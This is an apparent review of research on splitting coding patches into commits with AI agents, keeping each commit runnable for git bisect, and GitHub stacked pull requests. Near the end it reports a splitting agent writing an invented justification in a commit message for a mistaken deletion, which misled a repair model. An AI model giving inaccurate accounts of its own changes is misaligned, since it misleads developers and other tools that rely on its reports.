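The six hunks of the timeout patch make 15 pairs. The developer's grouping, {h1, h3, h4}, {h2}, {h5, h6}, puts four of these pairs together, three in the fix and one in the release. Suppose an agent returns {h1, h3}, {h2, h4}, {h5, h6}, with the test in the same commit as the parser refactoring. Two of the three pairs it puts together are correct. E is 3 × 4 / 15 = 0.8, so the score is (2 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8) = 0.44.

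The table compares several groupings of this patch. The last column shows the accuracy measure from the earlier tests on artificial composites.

| Grouping | A | S | ARI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the developer's | 4 | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| Version number and changelog separated | 3 | 3 | 0.81 | 83% |
| Test placed with the refactoring | 3 | 2 | 0.44 | 83% |
| Everything in one commit | 15 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
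| One commit per hunk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| One commit per file | 1 | 0 | −0.12 | 50% |

One commit per file scores below zero because the only pair it puts together, h1 and h2, is wrong. The second and third rows each have one hunk out of place, so they have the same accuracy, but their ARI is very different. Separating the changelog from the version number breaks one correct pair, while moving the test breaks two and creates a wrong one.

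The adjustment for chance matters because most pairs of hunks belong in different commits. The draft *Evaluating Untangling Tools* uses the plain Rand index, which is the share of pairs that are either together in both groupings or separate in both. By that measure, making one commit per hunk would score 11/15, or 0.73, on the timeout patch, even though it requires no understanding of the code.

### What the agents scored

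Every method except random grouping scored at least 0.988 out of 1 on replay. High scores are expected because hunks from a single diff do not overlap and can usually be applied in any order. A history that replays perfectly can still contain versions that do not run.

The methods differed much more in how well they grouped the hunks.

| Method | Average ARI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 0.459 |
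| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.425 |
| One commit per file | 0.340 |
| MiniMax in Claude Code | 0.306 |
| Kimi in Claude Code | 0.288 |

Making one commit per file works badly on the timeout patch but fairly well on average, because developers' commits often follow file boundaries. It beat two of the four agents. Grouping changes only by code dependencies did poorly, as ClusterChanges did in the earlier tests.

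GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 were clearly ahead of the other two agents but too close to each other to rank. They also ran in different programs, Codex CLI and Claude Code, which may have affected the results, and the researchers ran each agent only once per episode. The published 95% confidence intervals are slightly odd. MiniMax's runs from 0.31 to 0.37, so its average of 0.306 is at the bottom when it should be near the middle. The researchers may have calculated the intervals from slightly different data than the averages.

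The gap between agents grew with episode difficulty, which the researchers judged by the number of commits and the size of the diff. On the hardest episodes, GPT-5.4 still scored 0.414, while Kimi fell to 0.120. Agents often made about the right number of commits but put the wrong hunks in them, so knowing the right number would not have solved the problem.

Some agents also omitted or duplicated hunks. GPT-5.4 assigned every hunk exactly once in 798 of the 800 episodes, but GLM-5 did so in 712, MiniMax in 652 and Kimi in 550. Lin and colleagues repaired the faulty answers before scoring them, by putting missing hunks in a final commit and deleting duplicates. This slightly inflates the scores, although the broad ranking stayed the same when they excluded the repaired answers. A program can detect such mistakes and prompt the agent to try again.

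Memorization does not seem to explain the scores, even though all ten projects are public. All four agents scored higher on episodes from after their training data ended, with gains ranging from 0.007 for Kimi to 0.163 for GPT-5.4. The later episodes may have been easier, however.

### Real changes and artificial ones

Researchers tested most earlier methods on artificial composites, which can be easier to split than real ones. To measure the difference, Lin and colleagues built an artificial composite for each real episode, using the same number of commits but taking each commit from a different episode. They then ran a simple untangling program on both sets and told it the correct number of groups. It scored 0.333 higher on the artificial composites, almost twice the gap between the best and worst agents.

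Commits from different episodes tend to involve different files, names and topics, so the boundaries between them are fairly obvious. But commits that one developer makes within two days may change the same files, share a helper function or build on the same logic.

High scores on artificial composites therefore partly reflect how little the source commits had in common. It is unclear, for example, how much of the improvement Hou and colleagues reported for ColaUntangle would carry over to real patches. Subtracting 0.333 from the earlier scores would be wrong, however, because those scores use a different scale and the C# composites are probably closer to real work. Pârțachi and colleagues combined only commits that one developer had made close together.

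Results on real commits are mixed. *Detect Hidden Dependency to Untangle Commits*, the paper that introduced HD-GNN, includes 600 commits that people checked by hand. Zhu, Mao and colleagues tested Atomizer and several older methods on this collection. The table shows the share of changed C# statements that each method grouped correctly.

| Method | Artificial composites | Real commits |
|---|---|---|
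| ClusterChanges | 11% | 9% |
| UTango | 45% | 39% |
| HD-GNN | 51% | 43% |
| Atomizer | 57% | 62% |

UTango and HD-GNN each scored about seven points lower on real commits than on artificial composites, while Atomizer scored almost five points higher. Experts labeled the real commits to study hidden dependencies, so the collection may have an unusual number of edits that belong together without any link in the code, which would favor a language model. In Java, however, UTango and HD-GNN did better on the real commits, probably because many of the artificial Java composites had so many purposes.

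*An empirical evaluation of commit untangling tools*, a 2023 conference abstract, warns that tools may do worse on real commits. *Evaluating Untangling Tools*, a draft, probably describes the same project, so the two should not count as separate evidence. The draft covers 809 real bug-fixing commits in which other researchers had separated the fix from the other changes by hand. Flexeme produced no grouping for 129 of them, and 85 of those failures were errors. Some of the errors may come from the Java version of Flexeme made for the study, since the original handles only C#. Flexeme also divided one commit into 21 groups, even after all the groups that contained no part of the fix were merged, so at least 20 groups must have held pieces of a single bug fix.

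### Two common mistakes

Lin and colleagues read a sample of the agents' working records and found two recurring mistakes. Agents group unrelated hunks, such as the timeout fix and the parser refactoring, because the hunks are in the same file. Agents also attach a supporting edit, such as a test or a helper function, to whatever change is nearest in the text. The timeout test could then be grouped with the parser refactoring, as in the grouping that scored 0.44.

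Both mistakes come from relying too much on location. Location is a reasonable guide, since a rule based only on files scores 0.340, but it fails on the patches that most need splitting. An agent has to separate neighboring hunks with different purposes and group hunks from several files that serve the same purpose.

The researchers tried to correct this with a set of hints called Dependency-Aware Commit Evidence (DACE). One program lists dependencies between hunks. Another finds similar hunks and warns when hunks seem to have different roles, for example when one changes behavior and its neighbor only tidies the code. The agent decides on the groups itself and can ignore any of the hints.

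| Agent | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.459 | 0.464 |
| GLM-5 | 0.425 | 0.419 |
| MiniMax | 0.306 | 0.381 |
| Kimi | 0.288 | 0.337 |

The hints helped MiniMax and Kimi but made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, which could probably already work out most of the dependencies by reading the code. Their remaining mistakes may have more to do with judgment calls that can't be settled with a list of dependencies, such as whether a small cleanup belongs with the feature that prompted it. Even with the hints, Kimi did only about as well as making one commit per file.

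MiniMax and Kimi seem to have gained mainly because the warnings discouraged them from lumping together hunks in the same file. However, the researchers tested the two programs only together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Dependencies seem to work better as hints than as a rule, since grouping by them alone did so badly.

### What a score of 0.46 means

ARI is calculated with the developer's history as the only correct answer, so a grouping that differs from it is not necessarily wrong. An average of 0.46 also does not mean that 46% of the hunks are in the right place.

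In the timeout patch, giving the test h4 its own commit, as Mercurial's rules allow, lowers the score from 1 to 0.59. Giving the type change h3 its own commit as well lowers it to 0.33. A maintainer could reasonably accept either history. The grouping that wrongly puts the test with the parser refactoring scores 0.44, higher than the second history. ARI is therefore a poor guide to the quality of any single split, and Lin and colleagues use it only to compare averages over many episodes.

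The researchers also scored each agent against the other agents' groupings, to see whether the agents' ranking depended on the developers' habits. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 still scored higher than MiniMax and Kimi, though sometimes only slightly. Against Kimi's groupings, GPT-5.4 scored 0.446 and MiniMax scored 0.444.

GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 agreed with each other much more (ARI 0.591) than either did with the developers. Every agent except GPT-5.4 agreed more with each of the other agents than with the developers. The agents may share a sensible way of dividing changes that these developers did not follow, or they may all make the same mistakes, and ARI cannot show which.

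The containment check can help because it does not treat the developer's grouping as the correct answer. It worked for 151 episodes, which were harder than average.

| History | Containment |
|---|---|
| Developers | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.917 |
| GLM-5 | 0.871 |
| MiniMax | 0.827 |
| Kimi | 0.780 |

GPT-5.4's commits separated test failures almost as well as the developers' commits did, even though its ARI on these episodes was below its overall average of 0.459. This suggests that many of its differences from the developers' grouping do little harm, at least to someone who wants to undo one change without breaking another. The agents also ranked in the same order on this measure as on ARI, which is some evidence that ARI measures something useful.

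But the check can only detect misplaced edits that affect a modified test. If an agent put the changelog entry in the same commit as the parser refactoring, no test would fail, though a reviewer would notice. Leaving everything in one commit also trivially contains all failures, because they have no other commit to spread to. Lin and colleagues therefore also use a second measure, on which a single commit does worst.

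The results lack the most useful comparison, a second experienced developer's split of the same 800 patches, which would show how closely two people agree. If the two developers scored about 0.5 against each other, GPT-5.4 would be nearly as good as a person by this measure, but if they scored 0.9, it would be far behind. The closest evidence is from *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, in which people actively disagreed about the labels for about 11% of lines. Deciding whether a line is part of a bug fix is easier than dividing a whole patch into commits, so agreement on a full split would probably be lower.

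### Asking a language model to judge

One way to avoid a fixed answer key is to ask a language model which of two histories is better. *GitGoodBench* (Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov, 2025) does this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of its Git tasks is to turn a disorganized set of changes into a series of commits. The judge compares the agent's history with the developer's on the commit messages, how closely the changes within each commit are related, the order of the commits and their size. It makes the comparison twice, swapping the order of the histories, because language models can favor whichever answer comes first. The agent succeeds only if the judge picks its history both times.

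GPT-4o split the patch successfully in 14 of 60 cases (23.33%). Its overall success rate, which also covers reorganizing existing commits and resolving merge conflicts, was 21.11%.

In the other 77% of cases, some of GPT-4o's histories may still have been as good as the developer's, because they had to be better to succeed. An equally good history would count as a failure if the judge's choice changed when the two histories swapped positions. An agent that exactly copied the developer's grouping would score 1 by ARI but might fail here, though it could win with better commit messages. The researchers suggest using several models as judges to reduce bias.

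The splitting task is also narrower than in AtomicCommitBench. GPT-4o could sort only hunks from a single file, and the test program put all other changes in one final commit. This tests whether an agent can separate unrelated edits in the same file, but not whether it can connect a fix with a type definition and a test in other files, which agents often failed to do in AtomicCommitBench.

When Lindenbauer and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a terminal, it made no meaningful progress, partly because it struggled with Git's interactive commands, which wait for user input. They then built a tool that let it choose hunks by number. Agents in AtomicCommitBench also return hunk numbers, so neither result measures how well an agent can split a patch from start to finish with ordinary Git commands.

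### Patches written by agents

Human developers wrote all the changes in AtomicCommitBench. An agent's own patch could be harder to split if it is larger or mixes more purposes, or easier if the agent still has a record of its work or has made commits along the way.

Jiang and colleagues tested agent-written patches in October 2026, but they could not calculate ARI because they had no developer's history to compare the results with. Instead, they credited each test that failed before the patch and passed after it to the commit that made it pass permanently. If nearly all the credit goes to one commit, the split has probably not separated the patch's functions very well.

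With RucTangle, an agent the researchers built to split patches, the commit credited with the most of these tests accounted for 55% of them on average, compared with 61% to 74% for the four other methods. A lower share means the tests are less concentrated in one commit. But making one commit per hunk, which doesn't group edits by purpose, gave 61%, a lower share than Atomizer's. RucTangle's lead is therefore only weak evidence that its groups are better.

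Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.4, so the best score of 0.459 probably understates what current agents can do. The measures may also need to improve. GPT-5.4 was already within 0.005 of the developers on containment, which leaves almost no room to show further progress. A better agent could also still get a middling ARI by making sensible choices that differ from the developer's.

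## Ordering commits so that the code runs after each one

Sorting edits by purpose produces groups, but a Git history is a sequence, so the groups also need an order. The grouping scores in the previous sections don't measure order. An agent that groups the timeout patch perfectly but puts a commit before one it depends on still gets an ARI of 1. Lin and colleagues point out that most untangling tools stop after grouping the edits and don't produce a history.

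Almost every method in AtomicCommitBench produced a replayable history, meaning that its commits apply in order and result in the intended code. It is harder to make the history runnable, so that the code also loads and runs after every commit.

### Why every version has to run

The Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* tells contributors to ensure that the kernel "builds and runs properly after each patch in the ...", because somebody using `git bisect` to find an unrelated fault may land on any version, including an intermediate one that its author never expected anyone to use. The kernel's *Posting patches* adds that a half-applied series should still leave a working kernel. It also tells contributors to split the finished change in a way that makes sense rather than retrace how they wrote the code, which is also what an agent does when it splits a finished patch.

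Many projects also run automated checks before they accept a change, so they will probably reject a commit that stops the program from running.

*Fighting regressions with git bisect* (Couder, 2009) explains how Git handles versions that cannot be tested during a search. A test script returns 0 for a good version, 125 for an untestable one, and any other number up to 127 for a bad one. If a carelessly written script returns an ordinary failure when the program does not compile, Git marks that version as bad and may identify the commit that broke the build as the source of the regression.

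If the script given to `git bisect run` returns 125, Git skips that commit. Neighboring commits are often untestable too, so the search may end with several possible commits instead of one. Couder suggests squashing the commit that broke the code with the later one that repaired it, then searching the rewritten history.

Even if every version runs, bisect can identify the wrong commit. Suppose a contributor adds an option parser over four commits, and a fifth makes the program use it. A mistake in the second commit has no effect until the fifth, so bisect identifies the fifth. The kernel's developers therefore want each patch to activate the new code it adds, where possible.

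### Two edits that crash in either order

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small Python patch of three edits. Edit A changes the logging level. Edit B replaces the entry "local" with "sqlite" in a dictionary of available backends, and edit C changes the default backend from "local" to "sqlite". When another file imports bootstrap.py, bootstrap.py immediately looks up the default in the dictionary, so the two names have to match.

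| Edits applied | Entry in the dictionary | Default | Does bootstrap.py load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither B nor C | local | local | yes |
| B only | sqlite | local | no |
| C only | local | sqlite | no |
| B and C | sqlite | sqlite | yes |

The code crashes if it has only one of edits B and C, so they have to go in the same commit. Edit A can have its own commit before or after that one.

Links between definitions and uses would not reveal this problem, because neither edit uses what the other defines, and the lookup in bootstrap.py that connects them is not part of the patch. Running the code reveals the problem immediately.

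A programmer could still divide the switch into smaller steps by adding "sqlite" next to "local", then changing the default, then deleting "local". The code would run after each step, but this means splitting B into an addition and a deletion, which hardly seems worthwhile for such a small change.

### How RucTangle builds a history

RucTangle, Jiang and colleagues' tool, starts with a finished patch and the version of the code before it.

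1. **Plan.** The tool cuts the patch into edits. An agent explores the repository and proposes an ordered list of up to 20 commits, each with a message. It can also divide an edit further, for example if a new file contains several features.
2. **Validate.** The tool checks that every edit is in exactly one commit and that no commit is empty. If there are mistakes, the agent corrects them.
3. **Run the checks.** The tool applies the commits in order and checks whether each version runs.
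4. **Reorder.** If a version fails, the tool uses the error message to try a different order. If the message names a missing module that a later commit adds, for example, that commit can move forward.
5. **Revise.** If reordering does not help, a new agent session receives the plan and the error, and can regroup, reorder or split the edits. The tool allows two such sessions.
6. **Merge.** If a version still fails, the tool merges the commit with the next one, and keeps merging until the result runs.

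The error messages matter because there are too many orders to try them all. Eight commits can go in 40,320 different orders.

The last step resembles Couder's remedy. It always works if the finished patch runs, because in the worst case everything ends up in one commit. But it can also combine edits that were correctly separated. If the agent ordered the edits above as B, A, C and never corrected the plan, merging would put all three in the same commit, although the logging change has nothing to do with the backend.

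A version counts as "runnable" here if pytest, a Python testing tool, can find and load the project's tests. The tests do not have to pass, because the original patch may contain bugs and RucTangle has to preserve the patch's final code exactly. This standard is much weaker than the kernel's, under which contributors should also avoid introducing bugs in the middle of a series.

The check is even weaker in Python, which looks up most names inside a function only when the function runs. In the timeout patch, a version with the fix (h1) but without the type it needs (h3) might load normally and crash only when a session times out. A version with the new test (h4) but not the fix would also count as runnable, although the test would fail.

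Some older tools do something similar. According to Jiang and colleagues, SmartCommit avoids groupings that would cause compilation errors and puts each commit after the ones it depends on. Safe-commit, from 2009, finds edits that a programmer can commit without making more of the existing tests fail. This condition is stricter than RucTangle's. However, Safe-commit only selects some of the edits and does not arrange a whole patch into a sequence of commits.

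### Results on 131 agent patches

Jiang and colleagues compared RucTangle with four other methods on the 131 large agent patches described earlier. One of the four, Armchr, is an open-source tool that combines code dependencies with a language model.

| Method | Average number of commits | Histories that ran throughout | Tests that failed temporarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
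| One commit per hunk | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 6.5 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | 7.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

Every version in every RucTangle history ran, while 20.6% to 37.4% of the other methods' histories, depending on the method, had at least one version that failed. The percentages for Armchr and Atomizer exclude five patches for which they produced no replayable history.

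RucTangle's merging step guarantees a perfect score for any patch whose final version runs, so the commit counts are more informative. All but one of the 131 patches ended up as multiple commits, and the median history had eight.

The comparison also favors RucTangle because the other methods could not respond to a failed check. Armchr orders its own commits by dependencies, and the researchers ordered the other methods' groups similarly. Adding a merging step to any of these methods would make all its replayable histories runnable too, but with fewer commits. Comparing the number of commits left after merging would better show how much RucTangle's planning and revision contribute.

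The last column of the table gives the average share of tests passing in the final code that went from passing to failing along the way. RucTangle does not check whether tests pass, so its low figure is not built into the method in the same way. Part of the gap probably comes from versions that do not load, since their tests cannot pass.

Temporary failures can lead bisect to the wrong commit. As Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) explain in *BISCEPTER*, bisect relies on a test passing in every version before the faulty commit and failing in every version from then on. Suppose a test breaks in the third commit, passes again in the fourth, and breaks for a different reason in the seventh. If the search happens to test the third version, it will report the third commit as the source of a fault that came from the seventh.

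RucTangle was also the fastest of the three methods that use a language model, all of which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It averaged about 4.6 minutes per patch, compared with about 6 for Armchr and 25 for Atomizer.

### Whether a split history helps agents repair bugs

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a split history helps a coding agent repair faulty code. Their evaluation framework, TangleEval, measures whether the agent succeeds more often when it can see the faulty patch as a series of commits.

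The researchers collected 453 patches that had made previously passing tests fail. Six models wrote the patches, which came from SWE-CI, a benchmark in which agents develop a Python project over many rounds. In every case the agent had later fixed the failures itself, so the researchers knew a repair was possible.

A second agent then had up to 80 steps to repair the code. It always received the faulty code and information about the failing tests. Depending on the condition, it also received a history from Armchr, Atomizer or RucTangle, or no history. RucTangle's history came with the result of a bisect search, which identified the commit that had probably caused the failure. A repair counted as successful only if all the previously failing tests passed and no other test broke.

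The table compares repairs without a history to repairs with RucTangle's history and bisect result. The first two models made three attempts at each of the 453 patches, and the other four made one attempt at each of 150 sampled patches.

| Repair model | Success without history | Success with RucTangle | Target tests fixed without history | Target tests fixed with RucTangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
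| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% | 32.8% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% | 41.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% | 72.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% | 70.7% | 79.3% |

The first two models made about 60 and 70 more successful repairs in 1,359 attempts. Of the other four, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. These four results are less certain because each model had only one attempt per patch. GPT-6-Luna's decline from 75 repairs to 73, for example, could easily be chance.

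All six models fixed the target tests 6 to 11 percentage points more often with RucTangle's history. But five of them also broke other tests more often, which canceled out some or all of the benefit. GPT-6-Luna introduced new failures in 43.3% of its attempts, up from 34.0%.

One reason may be that the agents changed the code more often when they had a history, which gave them more chances to break something. Qwen3-Coder-Next left the code changed in 63.0% of its attempts with RucTangle's history and 56.0% without a history, and the other five models showed the same trend. Whatever the reason, anyone who gives an agent this kind of history should run the full set of tests on the repair, since checking only the tests that originally failed would make the method look much better than it is.

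The benefit may also be smaller for stronger models. The three models that succeeded about 30% of the time without a history gained 4 to 7 points, while the three that started at 50% or higher gained at most 3. Lin and colleagues' dependency hints also helped only the two weaker agents in AtomicCommitBench. It is unclear whether the strongest current models would gain anything, since none of them is among the six repair models.

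### How much the bisect result contributed

Only RucTangle's histories included a bisect result, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from splitting the patch. Armchr's and Atomizer's histories, which had no bisect result, raised the success rates of Qwen3-Coder-Next and Nemotron by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. RucTangle's additional gain could come from better commits, from knowing which commit to look at, or both.

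Other research suggests that knowing which commit caused a bug helps models repair it. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) asked models to repair 200 regression bugs, which break something that used to work. GPT-4o repaired 39 of them when given the change that caused each bug, 1.6 times as many as the best method without this information. The code of the faulty change helped more than its commit message did. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and a current one might need less help.

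Finding the faulty commit without help is still difficult, even for much stronger agents. *SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a bug report and the project's history and asked for the exact commit that introduced the bug. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, was right in 61.2% of 631 cases. On a sample of 300 cases, its score fell from 62.0% to 28.0% when it could see only commit messages and similar information, without the old code.

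Those agents could also run old versions of the code. By contrast, the repair agents in Jiang and colleagues' experiment could read earlier versions but not switch to them, so they could not easily run a bisect search, but they usually had only a few commits to choose from.

The researchers could have supplied bisect results for many of Armchr's and Atomizer's histories, as they did for RucTangle's. Bisect needs versions that run, which is an argument for counting its result as part of RucTangle's advantage. But roughly three quarters of the Armchr and Atomizer histories in the earlier test ran at every commit, and bisect can skip the occasional broken version. Supplying RucTangle's history without the bisect result would have been an even more direct test.

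### Fewer and larger commits

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept the bisect result but changed the size of the commits. They took 150 patches that RucTangle had split into at least four commits, and randomly merged neighboring commits until about half were left. Every version in the merged histories still ran, because it came from the original history. They then repeated the bisect search and gave Nemotron three attempts at each patch.

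| Nemotron's attempts | Original history | Halved history |
|---|---|---|
| Successful repair | 34.9% | 31.8% |
| All target tests fixed | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| New test failures | 25.6% | 28.4% |

Smaller commits did slightly better on all three measures. But the drop in success was about 14 repairs in 450 attempts, so it could be due to chance.

If the effect is real, it has several possible explanations. Halving the history by merging commits made the commit that bisect identified larger and also joined the commit messages. Because the merging was random, it must often have combined edits with different purposes, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of small commits from that of single-purpose commits.

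### When a commit message helps or misleads

Jiang and colleagues also read the records of some repair attempts. They chose patches where the same model had different results with and without RucTangle's history, so these cases show how a history can affect the result but not how often it does.

In one case, an agent working on pydantic-xml had added a call that marks part of an XML document as processed. The call also erases the contents of that part, and the agent had put it before the code that reads them. Without a commit history, Qwen3-Coder-Next deleted the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. In an attempt with the history, the model read in the commit message why the call was there and moved the call after the code that reads the contents. All the tests then passed.

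In the other case, an agent working on poethepoet, a command-line tool, had deleted the code that adds line breaks at the end of the help text, and eight tests failed. Nemotron made three attempts without a history and never fixed all eight. In one, it wrongly attributed the failures to code that trims the text, and fixed none of them. With RucTangle's history, it succeeded in all three attempts. In one, it inspected the commit that bisect had identified and restored the deleted code. In another, it also considered the trimming code as a cause, but checked an earlier version, found that the trimming predated the failures, and left that code unchanged.

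The same history caused trouble for Qwen3-Coder-Next. RucTangle's agent had no indication that the deletion was a mistake, and had invented a good reason for it in the commit message, writing that the line breaks were "redundant" because "callers already handle line breaks". Qwen3-Coder-Next found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, which was the correct repair. Each time, it then returned to the message and considered whether the tests were wrong instead, until it ran out of steps without changing anything. In a second attempt it questioned the repair in a similar way, but eventually restored the code and fixed all eight tests.

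## How stacked changes are built, reviewed and merged

When the code runs after every commit in a sequence, a programmer can submit the sequence as one pull request or as a stack, with a separate pull request for each commit. Programmers stack changes partly so they can keep working while earlier changes are in review. Suppose a programmer is adding product search to a shopping site. The search needs a product catalog, so the programmer writes that first and sends it for review. The catalog won't be in the main branch until its pull request merges, which often takes many hours.

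The programmer could wait for the catalog to be merged, or add the search to the catalog's pull request, which would then be larger and serve two purposes. With a stack, the programmer instead starts the search from the unmerged catalog branch and opens a second pull request on top of the first. InfoQ's *GitHub Targets Large Merge Problem with Stacked PRs* reports that Evan Priestley, who co-created the review tool Phabricator, named time spent waiting for reviews as a major reason for building the tool.

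### From emailed patches to GitHub's own stacks

The practice is older than modern review websites. Linux kernel developers send a large change by email as a series of patches that build on each other. Gerrit, a review site that Android and OpenStack use, supports the same habit. When a programmer uploads a commit whose parent is another change still in review, Gerrit links the two in a "relation chain". Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems*, found 29,580 chains in 15 projects. Chains became more common over time in ten of the projects and less common in four. (The paper's abstract gives 14 increases, but that figure includes the four declines.)

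Meta built Phabricator, which also links dependent patches. Firefox's developers still use it, along with a tool that turns a programmer's local commits into a linked series, according to Mozilla's *Phabricator vs GitHub*.

GitHub had no equivalent for years, so its users found workarounds. Yang (2018), in *Phabricator workflow vs. GitHub*, reported spending several days on a tool for sending stacked changes to GitHub. Contributors to LLVM, a compiler project, took a simpler approach. The documentation under review in Grossman's *Document alternative approach to stacked PRs* (2025) suggested adding a note such as "Depends on #123456" to the pull request's description and listing which commits belonged to another pull request.

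Graphite, a company founded by former Meta engineers, makes tools that add stacks to GitHub. Other tools, such as Sapling and Jujutsu, help programmers manage a chain of changes on their own computers. Sapling needs a separate tool for reviews, as Graphite's *Comparing Sapling vs Phabricator* points out.

GitHub introduced its own version in 2026, with a private preview on 13 April, a public preview on 30 July and a general release on 6 October.

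### Four layers instead of 1,721 lines

The shopping example comes from GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack*. A coding agent first delivers the whole feature as a single pull request with 1,721 changed lines, and the reviewer puts off reviewing it. The stacked version has four pull requests, which GitHub calls layers.

| Layer | What it adds | Branch it targets | What the reviewer checks |
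|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a product catalog with sample data | main | Are the types correct and the data validated? |
| 2 | a search service that reads the catalog | layer 1 | Does it validate input and return a stable format? |
| 3 | a chat assistant that answers from the search results | layer 2 | Does every answer come from a real result? |
| 4 | product cards in the chat | layer 3 | Does every card link to a real product? |

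A pull request's diff compares its branch with the branch it targets. The branch for layer 2 contains both the catalog and the search service, but it targets layer 1, so the diff shows only the search service. If it targeted main, the reviewer would see both.

GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* gives one main rule for dividing the work, which is that code must be in the same layer as the code it depends on, or in a higher one. This is the ordering problem from the previous section, but here the author usually solves it while writing the code rather than afterwards.

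In the shopping example, GitHub advises reviewers to read the stack from the top down to learn what the feature is for, then review it from the bottom up. Different people can review different layers at the same time. For example, a data specialist could check the catalog while a designer checks the cards. But if the layers depend closely on each other, GitHub's *Stack code changes in pull requests* recommends starting with the bottom one, because correcting it may change everything above.

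Stacking does not guarantee small reviews. GitHub gives no line counts for the four layers, but if they add up to the original 1,721 lines, they average about 430 each. This is still more than SmartBear's recommended maximum of 400.

The advice on tests is also questionable. In another example, which adds user logins to an app, GitHub puts all the unit tests in a separate final layer, contrary to Google's guide. If the lower layers merge first, the main branch contains untested code until the tests merge.

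### Correcting the bottom layer

In the shopping example, an automated reviewer finds two problems in the catalog after all four pull requests are open. The fix belongs in layer 1, but the other three branches started from the old version.

Suppose each layer has a single commit, labeled A to D, and the author adds the fix as a commit F. The branches then contain these commits:

| Branch | Before the fix | After the fix | After the rebase |
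|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | A | A, F | A, F |
| Layer 2 | A, B | A, B | A, F, B′ |
| Layer 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, F, B′, C′ |
| Layer 4 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, F, B′, C′, D′ |

The last column shows the result of a cascading rebase, which reapplies B on top of F, then C on top of the new B, and so on up the stack. B′ is a new commit even if its edits are identical to B's, because every Git commit records its parent.

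Until someone does this rebase, GitHub warns that the branches have diverged and blocks the merge. The author can run it with GitHub's command-line tool or click a button on the website. GitHub's *Managing stacked pull requests* explains that the button also moves the stack onto the latest version of main. All the automated checks then run again.

If F and B changed the same lines, the rebase on the author's computer stops at layer 2 and lists the files in conflict. The author can resolve the conflict and continue, or cancel and restore every branch to its earlier state. A rebase without conflicts can still break the code. If F renamed a catalog function that the search service calls from another file, the edits would not overlap, but layer 2 would no longer work. Running the checks again should catch this.

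Doing all this by hand is tedious. Koch, in *Making a Version of Stacked Diffs Work for a GitHub Org*, describes a small team that built its own stacks before GitHub's public preview. Whenever a review changed one pull request, someone had to update every later one in turn, which was the team's largest recurring burden.

During the preview, commits created by GitHub's rebase button lacked a cryptographic signature, which some projects require as proof of who made a commit. Rebasing could also cancel existing approvals in projects that discard them when the code changes. Since the general release, GitHub signs the new commits and keeps the approvals if the stack is unchanged apart from the move to a newer main, according to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests generally available* (2026). The announcement does not cover a stack whose bottom layer has changed, so layers 2 to 4 might still lose their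 approvals after the catalog fix in some projects.

### Merging all or part of a stack

According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, a layer can merge only under these conditions:

- It has the reviews and passing checks that the stack's final destination, usually main, requires.
- Every layer below it has them too.
- Each branch in the stack contains everything in the branch below.

The first condition fixes a problem with the older workarounds. Projects often enforce their rules only for pull requests that target main. In a homemade stack, only the bottom pull request targets main, so the others could go unchecked. Koch's team had this problem with its automated reviewer, which didn't run on the other pull requests until somebody started it by hand.

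Merging layer 2 of the shopping stack always merges layer 1 too. Layer 3 then targets main, and GitHub rebases layers 3 and 4. If someone closes layer 2 instead of merging it, layers 3 and 4 cannot merge until the author restructures the stack.

Squashing complicates the rebase. GitHub's *FAQ* gives an example with three layers of two commits each: A and B, C and D, E and F. When the first two layers merge, GitHub squashes them into two new commits, S1 and S2. The third branch still contains all six original commits. An ordinary rebase would try to reapply A, B, C and D on top of S1 and S2, which already contain the same edits, and could report false conflicts. GitHub therefore rebases only the commits after D, and the branch becomes S1, S2, E, F.

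Squashing a stack this way leaves one commit per layer on main, so a later bisect can still identify the layer that introduced a fault. Projects that keep the original commits can have GitHub add a merge commit. During the preview, GitHub made one merge commit for the whole group of pull requests, but since October it has made one for each.

GitHub's *Troubleshooting stacked pull requests* explains that merging a stack can fail partway, leaving the lower layers on main and the others open. This can happen even though GitHub calls the merge a single atomic operation, which normally means that everything merges or nothing does. Authors should therefore make sure that main works after each layer, even if they intend to merge the whole stack together.

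The shopping stack probably meets this standard. Nothing uses the catalog when it is first added, and nothing calls the search service until layer 3. Users would notice no change before that layer, when the assistant starts giving real answers, though without product cards.

Some projects can't be released in pieces. Koch's team, which was replacing parts of a live product, merged each reviewed part into a long-lived branch called a collector, then merged the collector into main at the end. The team squashed about a dozen parts into one enormous commit in that last merge, and later regretted it because it could no longer use bisect to find which part had introduced a bug. GitHub's stacks can target a branch other than main, so they would automate most of the upkeep on a collector, but the team would still have to keep it up to date with main.

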